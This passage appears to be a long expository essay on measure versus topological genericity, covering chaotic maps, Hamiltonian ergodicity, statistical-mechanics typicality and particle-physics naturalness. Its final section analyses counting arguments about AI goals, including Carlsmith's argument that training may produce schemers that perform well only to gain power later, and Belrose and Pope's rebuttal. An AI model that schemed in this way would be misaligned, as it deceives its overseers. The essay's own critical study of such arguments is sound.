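The rule f_a(x) = a − x², with the parameter a between 1.4 and 2, is a standard example in chaos theory. Golmakani, Koudjinan and colleagues (2020), in *Rigorous numerics for critical orbits in the quadratic family*, call a parameter *regular* if almost every starting point that stays bounded approaches the same repeating cycle. They call it *stochastic* if time averages along the orbit of almost every such point converge to the averages of a single invariant distribution that has a density.

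At a ≈ 1.7549, for example, 0 moves to 1.7549, then to −1.3247, then back to 0. The slope of the three-step map is the product of the slopes −2x at these points, which is zero, so the cycle attracts nearby points. A small change in a moves the cycle slightly and keeps the product below 1 in absolute value, so nearby parameters are regular too. The same argument shows that the regular parameters form an open set. Jacek Graczyk and Grzegorz Świątek, and independently Mikhail Lyubich, proved in the 1990s that they are also dense, which was much harder.

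At a = 2, substituting x = 2 cos t turns the rule into t → π − 2t, which doubles the distance between nearby angles. This parameter is stochastic. Michael Jakobson proved in the early 1980s that the stochastic parameters have positive total length, although they are nowhere dense. Later versions of the proof follow the orbit of 0, where the slope vanishes. At step n they discard the parameters for which this orbit has returned to within a certain distance of 0, and that distance shrinks exponentially with n. The discarded lengths add up to less than the whole, as in the construction of a fat Cantor set.

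Lyubich later proved, in *Almost every real quadratic map is either regular or stochastic*, that no third kind of parameter has positive length. The best estimates of the two lengths are very unequal in quality:

- **Regular.** Researchers have verified cycles on nearly 5 million intervals of the equivalent family λx(1 − x), where a = λ(λ − 2)/4. These intervals fill at least 10.2% of the relevant range of λ.
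- **Stochastic.** *Computable conditions for the occurrence of non-uniform hyperbolicity* gave the first explicit bound, by studying the interval from 2 − 10^−4990 to 2. About 97% of that interval is stochastic, so the total length is at least 10^−5000.

Golmakani and colleagues divided the range of a into almost 4 million pieces. Pieces covering almost 90% of the range have a property that suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of their parameters are stochastic. According to *Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (Pilarczyk, Palczewski and Luzzatto, 2025), a heuristic argument also suggests that the known regular intervals contain nearly all the regular parameters. If so, regular behaviour, which is generic, has a probability of only about 10%.

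### Hamiltonian mechanics

In a frictionless mechanical system, a function H called the *Hamiltonian* gives the energy of each state and determines the motion. By Liouville's theorem, the motion preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta. Each trajectory stays on a surface of constant energy. The motion is *ergodic* on that surface if every set of states that it maps to itself has either zero or full volume there. Almost every trajectory then spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume.

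An *integrable* system with n degrees of freedom is far from ergodic, because it has n independent conserved quantities. If two springs do not interact, for example, the energy of each stays constant. A trajectory of an integrable system typically winds around an n-dimensional torus. Adding a small interaction changes the Hamiltonian from H₀ to H₀ + λH₁. According to *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics* (2026), Poincaré proved that a generic interaction leaves no analytic conserved quantity except energy, which seemed to suggest that the perturbed systems are ergodic.

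The Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser (KAM) theorem shows that if the frequencies of H₀ vary suitably from torus to torus, the tori with sufficiently irrational frequency ratios survive for small λ, slightly deformed. The proof has to control the same small divisors as for circle maps. The surviving tori fill all but a fraction of order √λ of the volume. We can divide them into two groups of positive volume, and the motion never leaves either group, so the system is not ergodic. This is compatible with Poincaré's theorem, because an analytic conserved quantity would also have to exist in the dense set of gaps left by the destroyed tori.

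According to *The Symmetries of Solitons*, the tori survive when the perturbation is small in a suitable C^k topology, which takes derivatives into account. Lawrence Markus and Kenneth Meyer used the KAM theorem in a 1974 memoir about infinitely differentiable Hamiltonians on a compact space of states. They worked in the Whitney topology, where two Hamiltonians are close if their values and all their derivatives are close. They call a Hamiltonian ergodic if the motion is ergodic for a dense set of energies, and they proved that non-ergodic Hamiltonians are generic. A generic Hamiltonian has a single lowest point, near which the system resembles a set of weakly interacting springs, so KAM tori survive at energies just above the minimum.

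John Oxtoby and Stanisław Ulam had proved in 1941 that ergodicity *is* generic among the volume-preserving homeomorphisms of spaces such as a cube. They used the uniform topology, which makes ergodicity easier to obtain. If a square is divided into many tiny squares, a volume-preserving map can be approximated by one that shuffles them in a single long cycle, visiting each equally often. A homeomorphism can imitate this shuffle except on a set of small area. Its derivatives may be enormous, so the change can break every invariant torus while moving each point only slightly.

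The two theorems are compatible because smooth maps form a meager set among the homeomorphisms. Markus and Meyer's topology is more relevant to a mechanical system with smooth forces.

### Starting points without averages

For a fixed rule, Birkhoff's ergodic theorem implies that the time average of any bounded quantity exists for all starting points outside a set that is null for every invariant probability measure. In many chaotic systems, this exceptional set is comeager.

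The quadratic map 2 − x² is an example. Almost every starting point between −2 and 2 has a long-run average position of 0. The points 1 and −2 are fixed, and the points that eventually land on 1 are dense, as are those that land on −2. For instance, 0 moves to 2 and then to −2. Any starting point close enough to one of these points has nearly the same running average after a given number of steps. By the argument used earlier for coin tosses, the running average from a generic starting point therefore comes arbitrarily close to both 1 and −2 infinitely often.

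Every invariant measure has an average position m between −2 and 1, because m equals 2 minus the average of x², and the average of x² is at least m², so m ≤ 2 − m². The running average of a generic orbit therefore swings between the two most extreme values possible, as it does for a generic run of coin tosses.

A point has *historic behaviour* if the time averages of some quantity along its orbit do not converge. *Abundance of wild historic behavior* (2016) credits Dowker and Takens with the result that historic behaviour is generic, and *Genericity of historic behavior for maps and flows* (2021) extends it to a wide class of systems, including the geometric Lorenz attractor, a model of a chaotic flow. If the time averages of a bounded quantity do not converge, neither do any of its higher-order averages, which are averages of those averages. *Historic behavior in non-hyperbolic homoclinic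 classes* (2019) reports that in uniformly hyperbolic systems, where nearby orbits separate or converge at exponential rates, the set of points with historic behaviour also has full Hausdorff dimension. This set still has measure zero for every invariant measure.

### Typicality in statistical mechanics

A gas released from the left half of a box spreads out and stays spread out. Ludwig Boltzmann explained this by the overwhelming number of microscopic states that look like equilibrium. Physicists such as Sheldon Goldstein and Joel Lebowitz now say that *typical* states behave this way.

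Physicists almost always measure "typical" by volume on the energy surface, and a calculation shows why category is unsuitable. Suppose each of 10^20 molecules is equally likely to be in either half of the box. The probability that the share in the left half differs from 1/2 by more than 10^−8 is below 10^−8000. But the states with over 90% of the molecules on the left contain a ball, so category can't distinguish this tiny set from one that fills half the space. Physicists also need most exceptions to be rare, whereas philosophers such as Lawrence Sklar have worried that a null set of exceptions might be comeager. In *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, Frigg and Werndl (2011) reply that the aim is only to show that the approach to equilibrium is very likely, which null exceptions don't affect.

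A harder problem is that a property typical of the whole energy surface, measured by volume, may not hold for the gas before it spreads. The states with every molecule on the left make up only 1/2^(10^20) of the volume, so all of them could be exceptions. We therefore need to know the share of exceptions among the states in which the gas might start.

This share depends on the dynamics. Springs that don't interact never exchange energy, so they never reach equilibrium, however large the equilibrium region is. In *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, Frigg (2009) distinguishes three versions of the typicality explanation and rejects two because they ignore the dynamics. Lazarovici and Reichert (2015) defend Boltzmann's account. In *Typical*, Wilhelm (2019) offers a general theory of how facts about what is typical can explain other facts, in physics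 and in everyday cases such as the short tails of bobcats.

Frigg and Werndl propose that gases are *epsilon-ergodic*, meaning ergodic apart from a region of very small volume ε. For this to guarantee that a gas starting on the left spreads out, ε must be very small compared with the volume of the starting region, which is 1/2^(10^20) here. They note that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the exceptions fill only a small share of the starting region. Epsilon-ergodicity alone doesn't imply this.

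### Which measure?

Volchan asks in *Probability as typicality* how one could justify a particular choice of measure. The usual answer is that a typicality measure should be invariant, because the number of states in a set shouldn't change just because time passes. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) concludes that this is the only good argument for the standard volume measure. But invariance can't be sufficient. For the map 2 − x², a distribution that puts all its probability on the fixed point 1 is invariant, and relative to it almost every state is fixed.

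Itamar Pitowsky tried to derive the typicality measure from counting. He gave equal weight to all strings of n binary digits, let n grow, and read the infinite strings as numbers between 0 and 1, which yields the uniform measure. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, objects that strings can be turned into numbers in other ways. Replacing each of Pitowsky's numbers y with sin²(πy/2) gives a measure with density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))). Unlike the uniform measure, this one is invariant under the map that sends x to 4x(1 − x). A number drawn uniformly has a 1% chance of being below 0.01, but after one step of the map the chance is about 0.5%. Under the invariant measure, it is 6.4% at every step.

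Werndl's own proposal links the typicality measure to how systems are prepared. No experimenter can control a gas finely enough for a tiny shift in a region of states to change the region's probability abruptly. David Malament and Sandy Zabell showed that distributions without such abrupt changes are exactly the absolutely continuous ones. Werndl requires a typicality measure to be invariant, to give zero to any set that has probability zero under every plausible preparation, and to give one only to sets that have probability one under all of them. The standard measures satisfy these conditions, and any other measure that satisfies them has the same null sets.

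*On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) likewise uses the measure to express "most", and claims that all absolutely continuous measures agree about it. They all give probability zero to sets of zero volume, but they can disagree about sets of small but positive volume, which are the ones that matter for gases. For example, the uniform distribution over states with every molecule in the left half of the container is absolutely continuous, yet it gives probability one to a set that the standard measure makes extremely small. For such sets, Werndl needs a stronger assumption that limits how much shifting a region slightly can change its probability.

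Another justification comes from observed frequencies. *Grand-Canonical Typicality* (2026) defends the uniform measure over quantum states against the charge that it merely expresses ignorance. Under this measure, most states look like thermal equilibrium, so a system in equilibrium should be typical. This argument connects the measure to laboratory observations but can't independently explain them.

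*Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) argues that choosing a measure cannot settle whether the actual world is typical, because measures describe sets and the actual world is a single point. If every point has measure zero, then every world belongs to some null set, so a typical world cannot be one that avoids all null sets. The paper instead calls a world typical if it is algorithmically random relative to the measure, in Per Martin-Löf's sense. The set of random coin-toss sequences is constructively meager, so this definition also agrees with measure rather than category.

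### The case for topology

Topological genericity is easier to justify when the Hamiltonian varies instead of the starting state, because Hamiltonians form an infinite-dimensional space without a natural volume. Nobody knows the forces between molecules exactly, so if ergodicity explains how gases behave, it seems reasonable to require that slightly different Hamiltonians also be ergodic. Markus and Meyer's theorem shows that this requirement fails under their definition of an ergodic Hamiltonian, and Gérard Emch and Chuang Liu called it the main no-go theorem for the ergodic approach.

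Frigg and Werndl answer that the theorem requires a compact space of states, which most mechanical systems lack. Under the theorem, a Hamiltonian also counts as non-ergodic because of its behaviour near the minimum energy, where real substances are solids or glasses. A gas could therefore remain ergodic at ordinary temperatures after a small change to the forces. They also reject objections based on the KAM theorem, because it covers only small perturbations of integrable systems, and molecules in a real gas repel each other strongly when they meet. In some units, Arnold's original proof allows perturbations only up to 10^−333 and Moser's up to 10^−48, and the known thresholds shrink rapidly as the number of particles grows.

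In *Demystifying typicality* (2012), Frigg and Werndl argue that epsilon-ergodic Hamiltonians are topologically typical among those of gases, in the Whitney topology, and that for such Hamiltonians, initial conditions that are typical in the sense of measure approach equilibrium.

The quadratic family shows the limits of the stability requirement. Every stochastic parameter has regular parameters arbitrarily close to it, so stochastic behaviour is never stable under small changes in a, yet it has positive probability and probably occurs for most parameters. A regular parameter whose cycle has a million steps also looks chaotic when observed with ordinary instruments. Pilarczyk and colleagues explain that one can instead define properties at a given resolution. The Hénon map, a two-dimensional relative of the quadratic map, has an attractor at its classical parameter values that mixes at every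 resolution coarser than 10^−5. Mathematicians proved this by computer without knowing whether the attractor is a periodic cycle.

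## Naturalness arguments in particle physics

Particle physicists have asked which values of the constants in the laws of nature are typical, a question similar to the one in the previous section about the starting states of a gas. According to the principle of *naturalness*, a theory is suspect if it matches observation only when its parameters are finely tuned against each other. This principle has guided much of the search for new particles since the 1980s.

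### The cancellation in the Higgs mass

The Higgs boson, which physicists discovered in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, has a mass of about 125 GeV. A GeV is a unit of energy, and a proton has a mass of roughly 1 GeV. The Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, treats the squared mass of the Higgs as a sum:

m_H² = m₀² + κΛ²

The *bare* term m₀² is a free parameter. The second term is a quantum correction from short-lived particles that constantly appear in empty space and interact with the Higgs. The *cutoff* Λ is the highest energy at which the theory still holds, and κ is about 0.03 (Giudice 2008, *Naturally Speaking*).

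If the Standard Model holds up to 10^19 GeV, roughly the energy at which quantum effects of gravity become strong, the correction is 0.03 × 10^38 = 3 × 10^36 GeV². But m_H² is 15,625 GeV², so the bare term must be negative and cancel all but one part in 2 × 10^32 of the correction. Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip a millimetre wide.

With a cutoff of 10 TeV (10,000 GeV), the bare term has to cancel all but one part in 192 of the correction. At 1 TeV the correction is only about twice the observed value, so the cancellation need not be fine. Physicists who trusted naturalness therefore expected new particles to modify the theory at around 1 TeV.

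The problem also arises without a cutoff, which answers the objection that nobody can observe the bare term or the correction separately. Giudice recounts that Gildener and Weinberg found it in 1976 in theories that unify the forces at very high energies. These theories contain particles with masses of 10^14 to 10^16 GeV, whose contributions to the Higgs mass must cancel to better than one part in 10^24.

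### 't Hooft's criterion

Some small parameters do not need a cancellation. In lectures in 1979, Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a parameter, measured in units of the cutoff, may be much smaller than 1 only if setting it to zero gives the theory an additional symmetry. The electron mass meets this condition. Setting it to zero would give the theory a *chiral* symmetry, which treats left-handed and right-handed electrons separately. Quantum corrections to the electron mass are therefore proportional to the mass, so a small mass stays small. The Standard Model has no symmetry that protects the Higgs mass in this way.

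Supersymmetry would pair every known particle with a partner, and their contributions to the Higgs mass would cancel if their masses were equal. Since nobody has seen the partners, they must be heavier than the known particles, so the cancellation is incomplete and becomes less complete as the partners' masses increase.

Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, notes that 't Hooft's criterion gives a sufficient condition for a small parameter to be stable and doesn't imply that a small parameter not protected by a symmetry is improbable. The criterion also isn't a claim about generic theories, because a symmetry imposes equations on the constants, and the theories that satisfy them form a null, nowhere dense set among those where the constants vary freely.

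### The Barbieri–Giudice measure

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice introduced a measure of how finely a theory is tuned. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be its parameters, and let M_Z be the mass of the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force whose mass (about 91 GeV) is on the same scale as that of the Higgs. The measure is

Δ = max over i of |(a_i/M_Z²) · ∂M_Z²/∂a_i|,

which is roughly the percentage change in M_Z² when the most sensitive parameter changes by 1%. By convention, Δ = 10 means 10% tuning and Δ = 100 means 1% tuning.

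*Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (Wells, 2018) uses the model z = x − y, where x and y lie between 0 and 1. If x = 0.51 and y = 0.50, then z = 0.01. Raising x by 1%, to 0.5151, raises z by 51%, to 0.0151, so Δ, the ratio of the percentage change in z to a small percentage change in x, is 51. For z = x², Δ is 2 even if z is 10^-32. A large Δ therefore indicates that z is small because x and y nearly cancel, and a small z alone does not make Δ large.

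The tuning number Δ also depends on which quantities count as the parameters. If we treat y and z as the parameters and define x as y + z, the same point has Δ = 1, because z is now an input. Profumo concludes that a tuning number can't be a fact about the world on its own. A defender can reply that y and z aren't the fundamental parameters, but this requires some knowledge of the theory that holds at high energies.

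### Near-cancellation and probability

Exact cancellation between x and y is negligible both topologically and in measure, like a tie between two utilities. But the Higgs mass is not zero, so this fact doesn't make its value surprising. The set of near-cancellations contains a ball, as does the set of near-violations of faithfulness in causal diagrams, so it isn't negligible in either sense. The naturalness argument therefore needs a probability measure over parameters.

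Wells defines fine-tuning as the sum of the sensitivities to x and y, which is (x + y)/|x − y|, and draws x and y independently and uniformly. The points with tuning above T then fill 2/(T + 1) of the square. A logarithmic prior, under which every power of ten is equally likely, gives different answers. Here it covers the range from 10^-16 to 1:

| Event | Uniform prior | Logarithmic prior |
|---|---|---|
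| x and y differ by less than 0.01 | 2.0% | 77% |
| Tuning is above 100 | 2.0% | 0.11% |
| x is within 10^-32 of y, with y fixed at 0.03 | 2 × 10^-32 | 1.8 × 10^-32 |

Under the logarithmic prior, z is usually small because x and y are both small, and cancellations are rarer than under the uniform prior. The last row is closest to the Higgs problem with a cutoff at the Planck energy, because measured quantities fix κ at about 0.03 and only the bare term can vary. In that case, both priors make the observed value extremely improbable.

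The choice of prior matters more when we compare two theories. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) compares a theory where M_Z² = μ² with one where M_Z² = Λ² − μ², where μ is an unknown parameter and Λ = 10^18 GeV. If M_Z is known to within 1%, μ must lie within a 1% range in the first theory and a range 10^32 times narrower in the second. With the same logarithmic prior on μ in both theories, the observed mass is therefore 10^32 times more probable under the first.

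Suppose μ² is uniform between 0 and Λ². Then Λ² − μ² is uniform too, so both theories give M_Z² the same distribution and the observation favours neither. Fowlie considers a family of priors that includes this one and objects that these priors only make the first theory as bad at predicting the Z mass as the second. That is true, but it doesn't show that the logarithmic prior is right.

The Barbieri–Giudice measure has a similar assumption built in. *The Landscape of Composite Higgs Models* (2026) notes that the measure's use of percentage changes is consistent only with logarithmic priors. *Precise interpretations of traditional fine-tuning measures* (Fowlie and Herrera, 2024) shows that the sensitivity to a parameter equals the factor by which the data favour an untuned theory over the tuned one.

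### Where does the distribution come from?

Hossenfelder (2018) argues in *Screams for Explanation* that naturalness arguments appeal to probabilities without a probability distribution. Physicists usually assume one with a width of about 1 and conclude that numbers near 1 are likely. A distribution of width 10^-14 would instead make differences of about 10^-14 typical. Anyone who objects that this distribution is itself finely tuned needs a distribution over distributions, and so on without end. We also can't estimate the distribution from data, because we observe only one set of laws.

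Such an argument went wrong in ancient astronomy. The ancient Greeks estimated that Saturn was 20,000 Earth radii away and assumed that the stars were at a similar distance. If the Earth moved, stars that close would appear to shift during the year. Nobody could see a shift, so they rejected the idea that the Earth moves. The stars are much farther away, and their distances aren't surprising once we know how stars form.

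Wells replies that we don't need to know the distribution exactly. A tuned point is as likely as any other point, but the whole tuned region is tiny, and physicists can define it before they know where the parameters lie. If the distribution is roughly flat on the scale of that region, landing there is improbable. If it is sharply peaked there, some deeper principle should explain the peak. Wells calls this the moderate position, between treating every large tuning number as a low probability and refusing to estimate probabilities at all. The argument is convincing to someone who already accepts that the distribution is probably smooth, but Hossenfelder questions that assumption.

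In *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025), Wells adds that the argument requires the constants to have come from some random process. Fowlie disagrees, because a probability can express a rational person's uncertainty about a constant that was never random. This answers the objection that there is only one universe, but the person still has to choose a prior. Hossenfelder had already argued that Bayesian methods just move the problem to the choice of prior.

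Hossenfelder also objects that Bayesian comparisons favour supersymmetric theories without counting the symmetry as an extra assumption. Fowlie accepts that someone could initially consider a theory without large corrections 10^32 times less plausible than one with them. The evidence would then make the two theories equally plausible, but it would still have changed the odds by a factor of 10^32.

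The philosopher Porter Williams separates naturalness from probability. In *Two Notions of Naturalness* (2018), he argues that the older notion of naturalness is an *autonomy of scales*, meaning that low-energy physics shouldn't depend sensitively on the details of physics at much higher energies. For example, you don't need to know about quarks to calculate the Moon's orbit. The Higgs mass violates this expectation whatever probability distribution one assumes.

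But Hossenfelder points out that the Moon's orbit would be just as independent of quarks in an unnatural theory. The Higgs mass is sensitive to changes in the constants themselves, which no physical process can bring about. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) cites Williams for the related point that the standard framework for separating energy scales doesn't guarantee the autonomy that naturalness requires. So the expectation of autonomy has held for other particles but may fail for the Higgs.

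In *What is the Hierarchy Problem?* (2025), Michael Peskin calls the Higgs problem the question in particle physics with the least consensus. Profumo cites Nathaniel Craig's survey *Naturalness* (2022) for the observation that the word covers several different ideas, and for the view that naturalness has become a norm physicists learn through training and peer review.

### A successful prediction

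The best evidence for naturalness comes from 1974. The neutral kaon has two forms whose masses differ by only 7 parts in 10^15. In a theory with three kinds of quark, the predicted difference grows as the square of the cutoff. Giudice calculates that the prediction would exceed the measured value unless new physics appeared below about 2 GeV.

Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used this reasoning to estimate the mass of a fourth quark, charm. Theorists had already proposed it for other reasons, and it would cancel most of the effect. *The Charm of Theoretical Physics (1958-1993)* (2017) gives their estimate as about 1.5 GeV. Later in 1974, experimenters discovered a particle of 3.097 GeV, made of a charm quark and its antiparticle. *Kaon and Charm Physics* warns against taking the estimate's accuracy too seriously, because the formula has large uncertainties. Vainshtein and Khriplovich had independently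 made similar inferences, according to Gaillard's own account, *Probing New Physics*.

Giudice gives two other cases where new particles appeared before a correction became too large: the positron for the electron mass, and the rho meson for the difference between the pion masses. Physicists recognised both as examples of naturalness only afterwards. Hossenfelder knows of no prediction based on naturalness other than charm. That prediction succeeded, but one success can't establish that the constants of nature generally avoid cancellations. Theorists also already had the charm quark in mind and needed only its mass, an advantage the Higgs argument lacks.

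### New particles near the Higgs mass

The first predictions for supersymmetry failed before the LHC opened. Giudice reports that requiring less than 10% tuning implied that LEP2, CERN's previous collider, would find supersymmetric particles. It didn't, and by 2008 the surviving models needed tuning of a few percent.

The LHC has found no supersymmetric particles either. Its two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, search for *squarks* and *gluinos*, the partners of quarks and of gluons (the carriers of the strong force). The partner of the top quark, the *top squark*, matters most for naturalness because the top quark makes the largest contribution to the Higgs mass. Recent results exclude the following masses, under specific assumptions about how the particles decay:

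- **Gluinos and squarks.** ATLAS excludes gluinos below 2.25 TeV and squarks up to 1.7 TeV in *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (2025).
- **Top squarks that decay to top quarks and unseen particles.** The ATLAS limit reaches 1.06 TeV in *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026), about 10% higher than before.
- **Top squarks that decay to many ordinary particles.** CMS excludes masses below 0.70 or 0.93 TeV, depending on the model, in *Search for top squarks in final states with many light-flavor jets* (2025).
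- **Heavy relatives of the gluon.** Some theories use an extra dimension of space, instead of supersymmetry, to explain the Higgs mass. CMS excludes the heavy gluons of one such theory between 0.5 and 5.5 TeV in *Search for new particles decaying into top quark-antiquark pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2026).

The gluino limit falls to about 1.2 TeV if the gluino is only slightly heavier than the unseen particle it decays into, according to *LHC Run-3, Dark Matter and Supersymmetric Spectra in the Supersymmetric Pati-Salam Model* (2026). For top squarks with similarly small mass differences, *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (2026) extends the earlier CMS limits from the same kind of search by 100 GeV.

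The expectation of new particles at around 1 TeV has therefore mostly failed, but the LHC hasn't shown that the Higgs mass is tuned to one part in 10^32. That figure assumes that the Standard Model holds up to the Planck energy. If new physics begins at 10 TeV, the tuning in Wells's sense is about 383, which is surprising but not absurd, with a probability of about 0.5% under his uniform prior.

The exclusions also show a weakness of the Barbieri–Giudice measure, which evaluates one point in parameter space at a time. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) notes that some supersymmetric models in unexcluded corners of that space still count as natural, even though the LHC has eliminated much of the space around them. Measuring the surviving fraction would account for the excluded space, but *Naturalness of the relaxion mechanism* (2016) points out, about one such proposal, that the fraction depends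 on the measure assigned to the parameter space.

Giudice wrote in 2008 that the naturalness criterion would fail if the LHC found nothing new at the TeV scale. In 2017 he published *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*. According to *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024), he still wants to keep naturalness as a significant criterion, whereas Hossenfelder would abandon it.

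CERN shut down the LHC for an upgrade in June 2026 and plans to resume full operation in 2030, according to RMF24's *CERN wyłącza Wielki Zderzacz Hadronów. Nadchodzi HiLumi LHC* (2026). *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) gives a projected reach of about 3.2 TeV for gluinos. Finding a gluino at that mass would support supersymmetry, but the theory would need more tuning than physicists once considered acceptable.

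### The cosmological constant

The cosmological constant is the energy density of empty space, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Like the Higgs mass, it is the sum of a free term and quantum corrections, but its corrections grow as the fourth power of the cutoff. Profumo reports that they exceed the observed value by about 120 orders of magnitude for a cutoff at the Planck energy, and by about 60 for one near the Higgs mass. Giudice calculates that naturalness would require new physics at about 0.003 eV, less than a hundred-millionth of the electron's rest energy. Physicists have tested the Standard Model far above that energy and found no such new physics.

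Hossenfelder counts this as a clear failure of naturalness. Profumo argues that the autonomy of scales never applied to the energy of empty space, because that energy has observable effects only through gravity, and physicists have no reliable theory of gravity at the energies that matter. This explains why the prediction could fail without discrediting autonomy elsewhere. But Giudice had already asked whether the explanation of the Higgs mass might also depend on gravity or on the history of the universe.

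One proposal is that many universes exist with different constants, and that observers can arise only in the few with suitable values. In that case, a probability distribution over constants would describe something real. Physicists would still have to find the correct distribution, which Hossenfelder notes they already recognise as an unsolved difficulty, the *measure problem*.

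## Which notion claims about "most goals" rely on

Claims about the goals of AI systems have a measure problem like the one in cosmology. The first section gave two MIRI statements, that staying in operation helps with "almost any goal" and that most possible goals of a superintelligence would be very bad for us. The first can't mean that the exceptions are null or meager, because the set of reward functions that make shutting down optimal for the earlier robot contains a ball, which is neither. Both statements are about a fraction of possible goals, which depends on a probability measure, and MIRI doesn't specify one for either.

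### Exact and approximate matches

Suppose the designers of an AI want it to have the utility function u, defined on n outcomes. Under any distribution with a density, the AI has exactly u with probability zero. If there are at least three outcomes, the probability is still zero when every rescaled version au + b counts as a match, because these functions lie in a plane. In a space of utility curves, the plane is shy and meager.

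This result doesn't show that AI systems will almost certainly be misaligned, because it holds equally for a utility function that counts paperclips. People can describe only countably many goals in words, since every description is a finite string of letters. All the goals that anyone could describe, good or bad, therefore form a null and meager set.

A goal close enough to u would do. The functions within 0.1 of u at every outcome contain a ball, so we can't use null sets or category to judge whether such a match is likely. If the values of u lie between 0.1 and 0.9, these functions fill 0.2^n of the cube, which is 0.8% for three outcomes and about 10^-70 for a hundred. The fraction is tiny because of the number of dimensions, and a neighbourhood of the paperclip function is just as small.

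Requiring closeness at every outcome is also stricter than most designers need. Suppose 50 of the 100 outcomes are acceptable and the AI brings about whichever one it values most. Under any exchangeable distribution without ties, it brings about an acceptable one with probability 1/2. If only one outcome is acceptable, the probability is 1%. So the fraction of aligned goals could be 10^-70, 1% or 50%, depending on what counts as aligned, even if everyone agrees on the distribution and on how to divide the world into outcomes.

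### Goals that a network can compute

A neural network computes a function that depends continuously on its parameters. The parameter settings with every parameter between −N and N form a compact set, so the functions they produce also form a compact set. Compact sets in an infinite-dimensional function space are shy and nowhere dense, as shown in the section on prevalence. The set of all functions a given network can compute is the union of these compact sets over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it is shy and meager. The set of functions that networks of any finite size can compute is also shy and meager, provided there are only countably many architectures.

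The functions that neural networks can represent are dense among the continuous functions on a bounded region, because large enough networks can approximate any of them. They are still a negligible set in both the topological and the measure sense, as the rationals are on the line. A generic or prevalent property of utility functions can therefore fail for every goal that a network can represent. For example, having no slope at any point is both generic and prevalent among continuous utility curves, but a network with finitely many standard units produces a curve with a slope at all but finitely many points.

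Language models have a maximum prompt length and so accept only finitely many prompts, which makes the dimension of their function space finite but enormous. If a model has fewer parameters than there are possible prompts, and its outputs depend smoothly on those parameters, it can produce only a null and meager set of functions, like the ten-parameter formula in the first section.

Null-set claims are more useful in the space of parameters. Suppose a network with analytic activation functions computes the reward for each outcome. As with collisions in language models, the parameter settings that give two outcomes equal reward form a null set unless every setting does so. When they form a null set, the probability of a tie remains zero after training if the parameters' distribution stays absolutely continuous.

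The conclusion can fail for ReLU networks because ties, though negligible in function space, can take up a large share of parameter space. Let the reward be a·max(0, wx + b), where coffee is x = 1 and tea is x = 2, and draw a, w and b independently from a standard normal distribution. With probability about 45%, both w + b and 2w + b are negative, so coffee and tea both get a reward of 0. If the training data contain only these two outcomes, gradient descent then never changes the parameters, so the tie remains. For a sum of ten such units, each with its own parameters, the probability of an initial tie is only about 0.03%.

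### The counting argument for scheming

The best-known argument about the number of possible goals concerns *scheming*, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets it out for models that get high reward. Suppose designers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly the period over which training gives the model an incentive to optimise. A non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It could value the coins, something closely correlated with getting them, or the reward.

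A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. If scheming is a good strategy for gaining power, it has a reason to perform well under any of these goals until it is safe to stop. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

If goals vary continuously, counting can't show that one class contains more goals than another, because each may contain as many goals as a line has points. If each class also contains a ball, Baire category can't rank them either. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the argument needs "an actual measure rather than a 'count'", although a real computer allows only finitely many parameter settings, which one could count.

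Carlsmith doesn't endorse this *strict* version, because it assumes that training picks individual models roughly uniformly. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If the city has no other kinds, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% under a uniform distribution over restaurants and 50% under a uniform distribution over cuisines. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

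Training may also select much more strongly than the count suggests. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio. As Carlsmith understands it, a very large training run may have over a million steps.

He gives more weight to a *hazy* version, which he calls unprincipled and informal. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to scheme and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise. His own estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25%, assuming standard methods produce a goal-directed model that understands its own training. The hazy version doesn't assume a uniform distribution, but it does rely on a judgment that the many ways to scheme aren't all extremely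 unlikely, and no theorem about the size of a set in goal space supplies that judgment.

### A parallel argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. A network that overfits can do anything on unseen problems, whereas one that generalises has to get them right, so "more" networks overfit.

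One of Belrose and Pope's examples is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that solve all the training problems is 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 − 992, which has over 430 million digits. Actual networks generalise, even though only a tiny share of these functions also solve more than half of the other problems. That share was too small for their software to compute, but a simple bound shows that it is below 10^-180,000,000, since a function chosen uniformly gets each of the other answers right with probability 1/19,999.

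Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why trained networks generalise well. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks often had parameters close to those of networks that generalised well.

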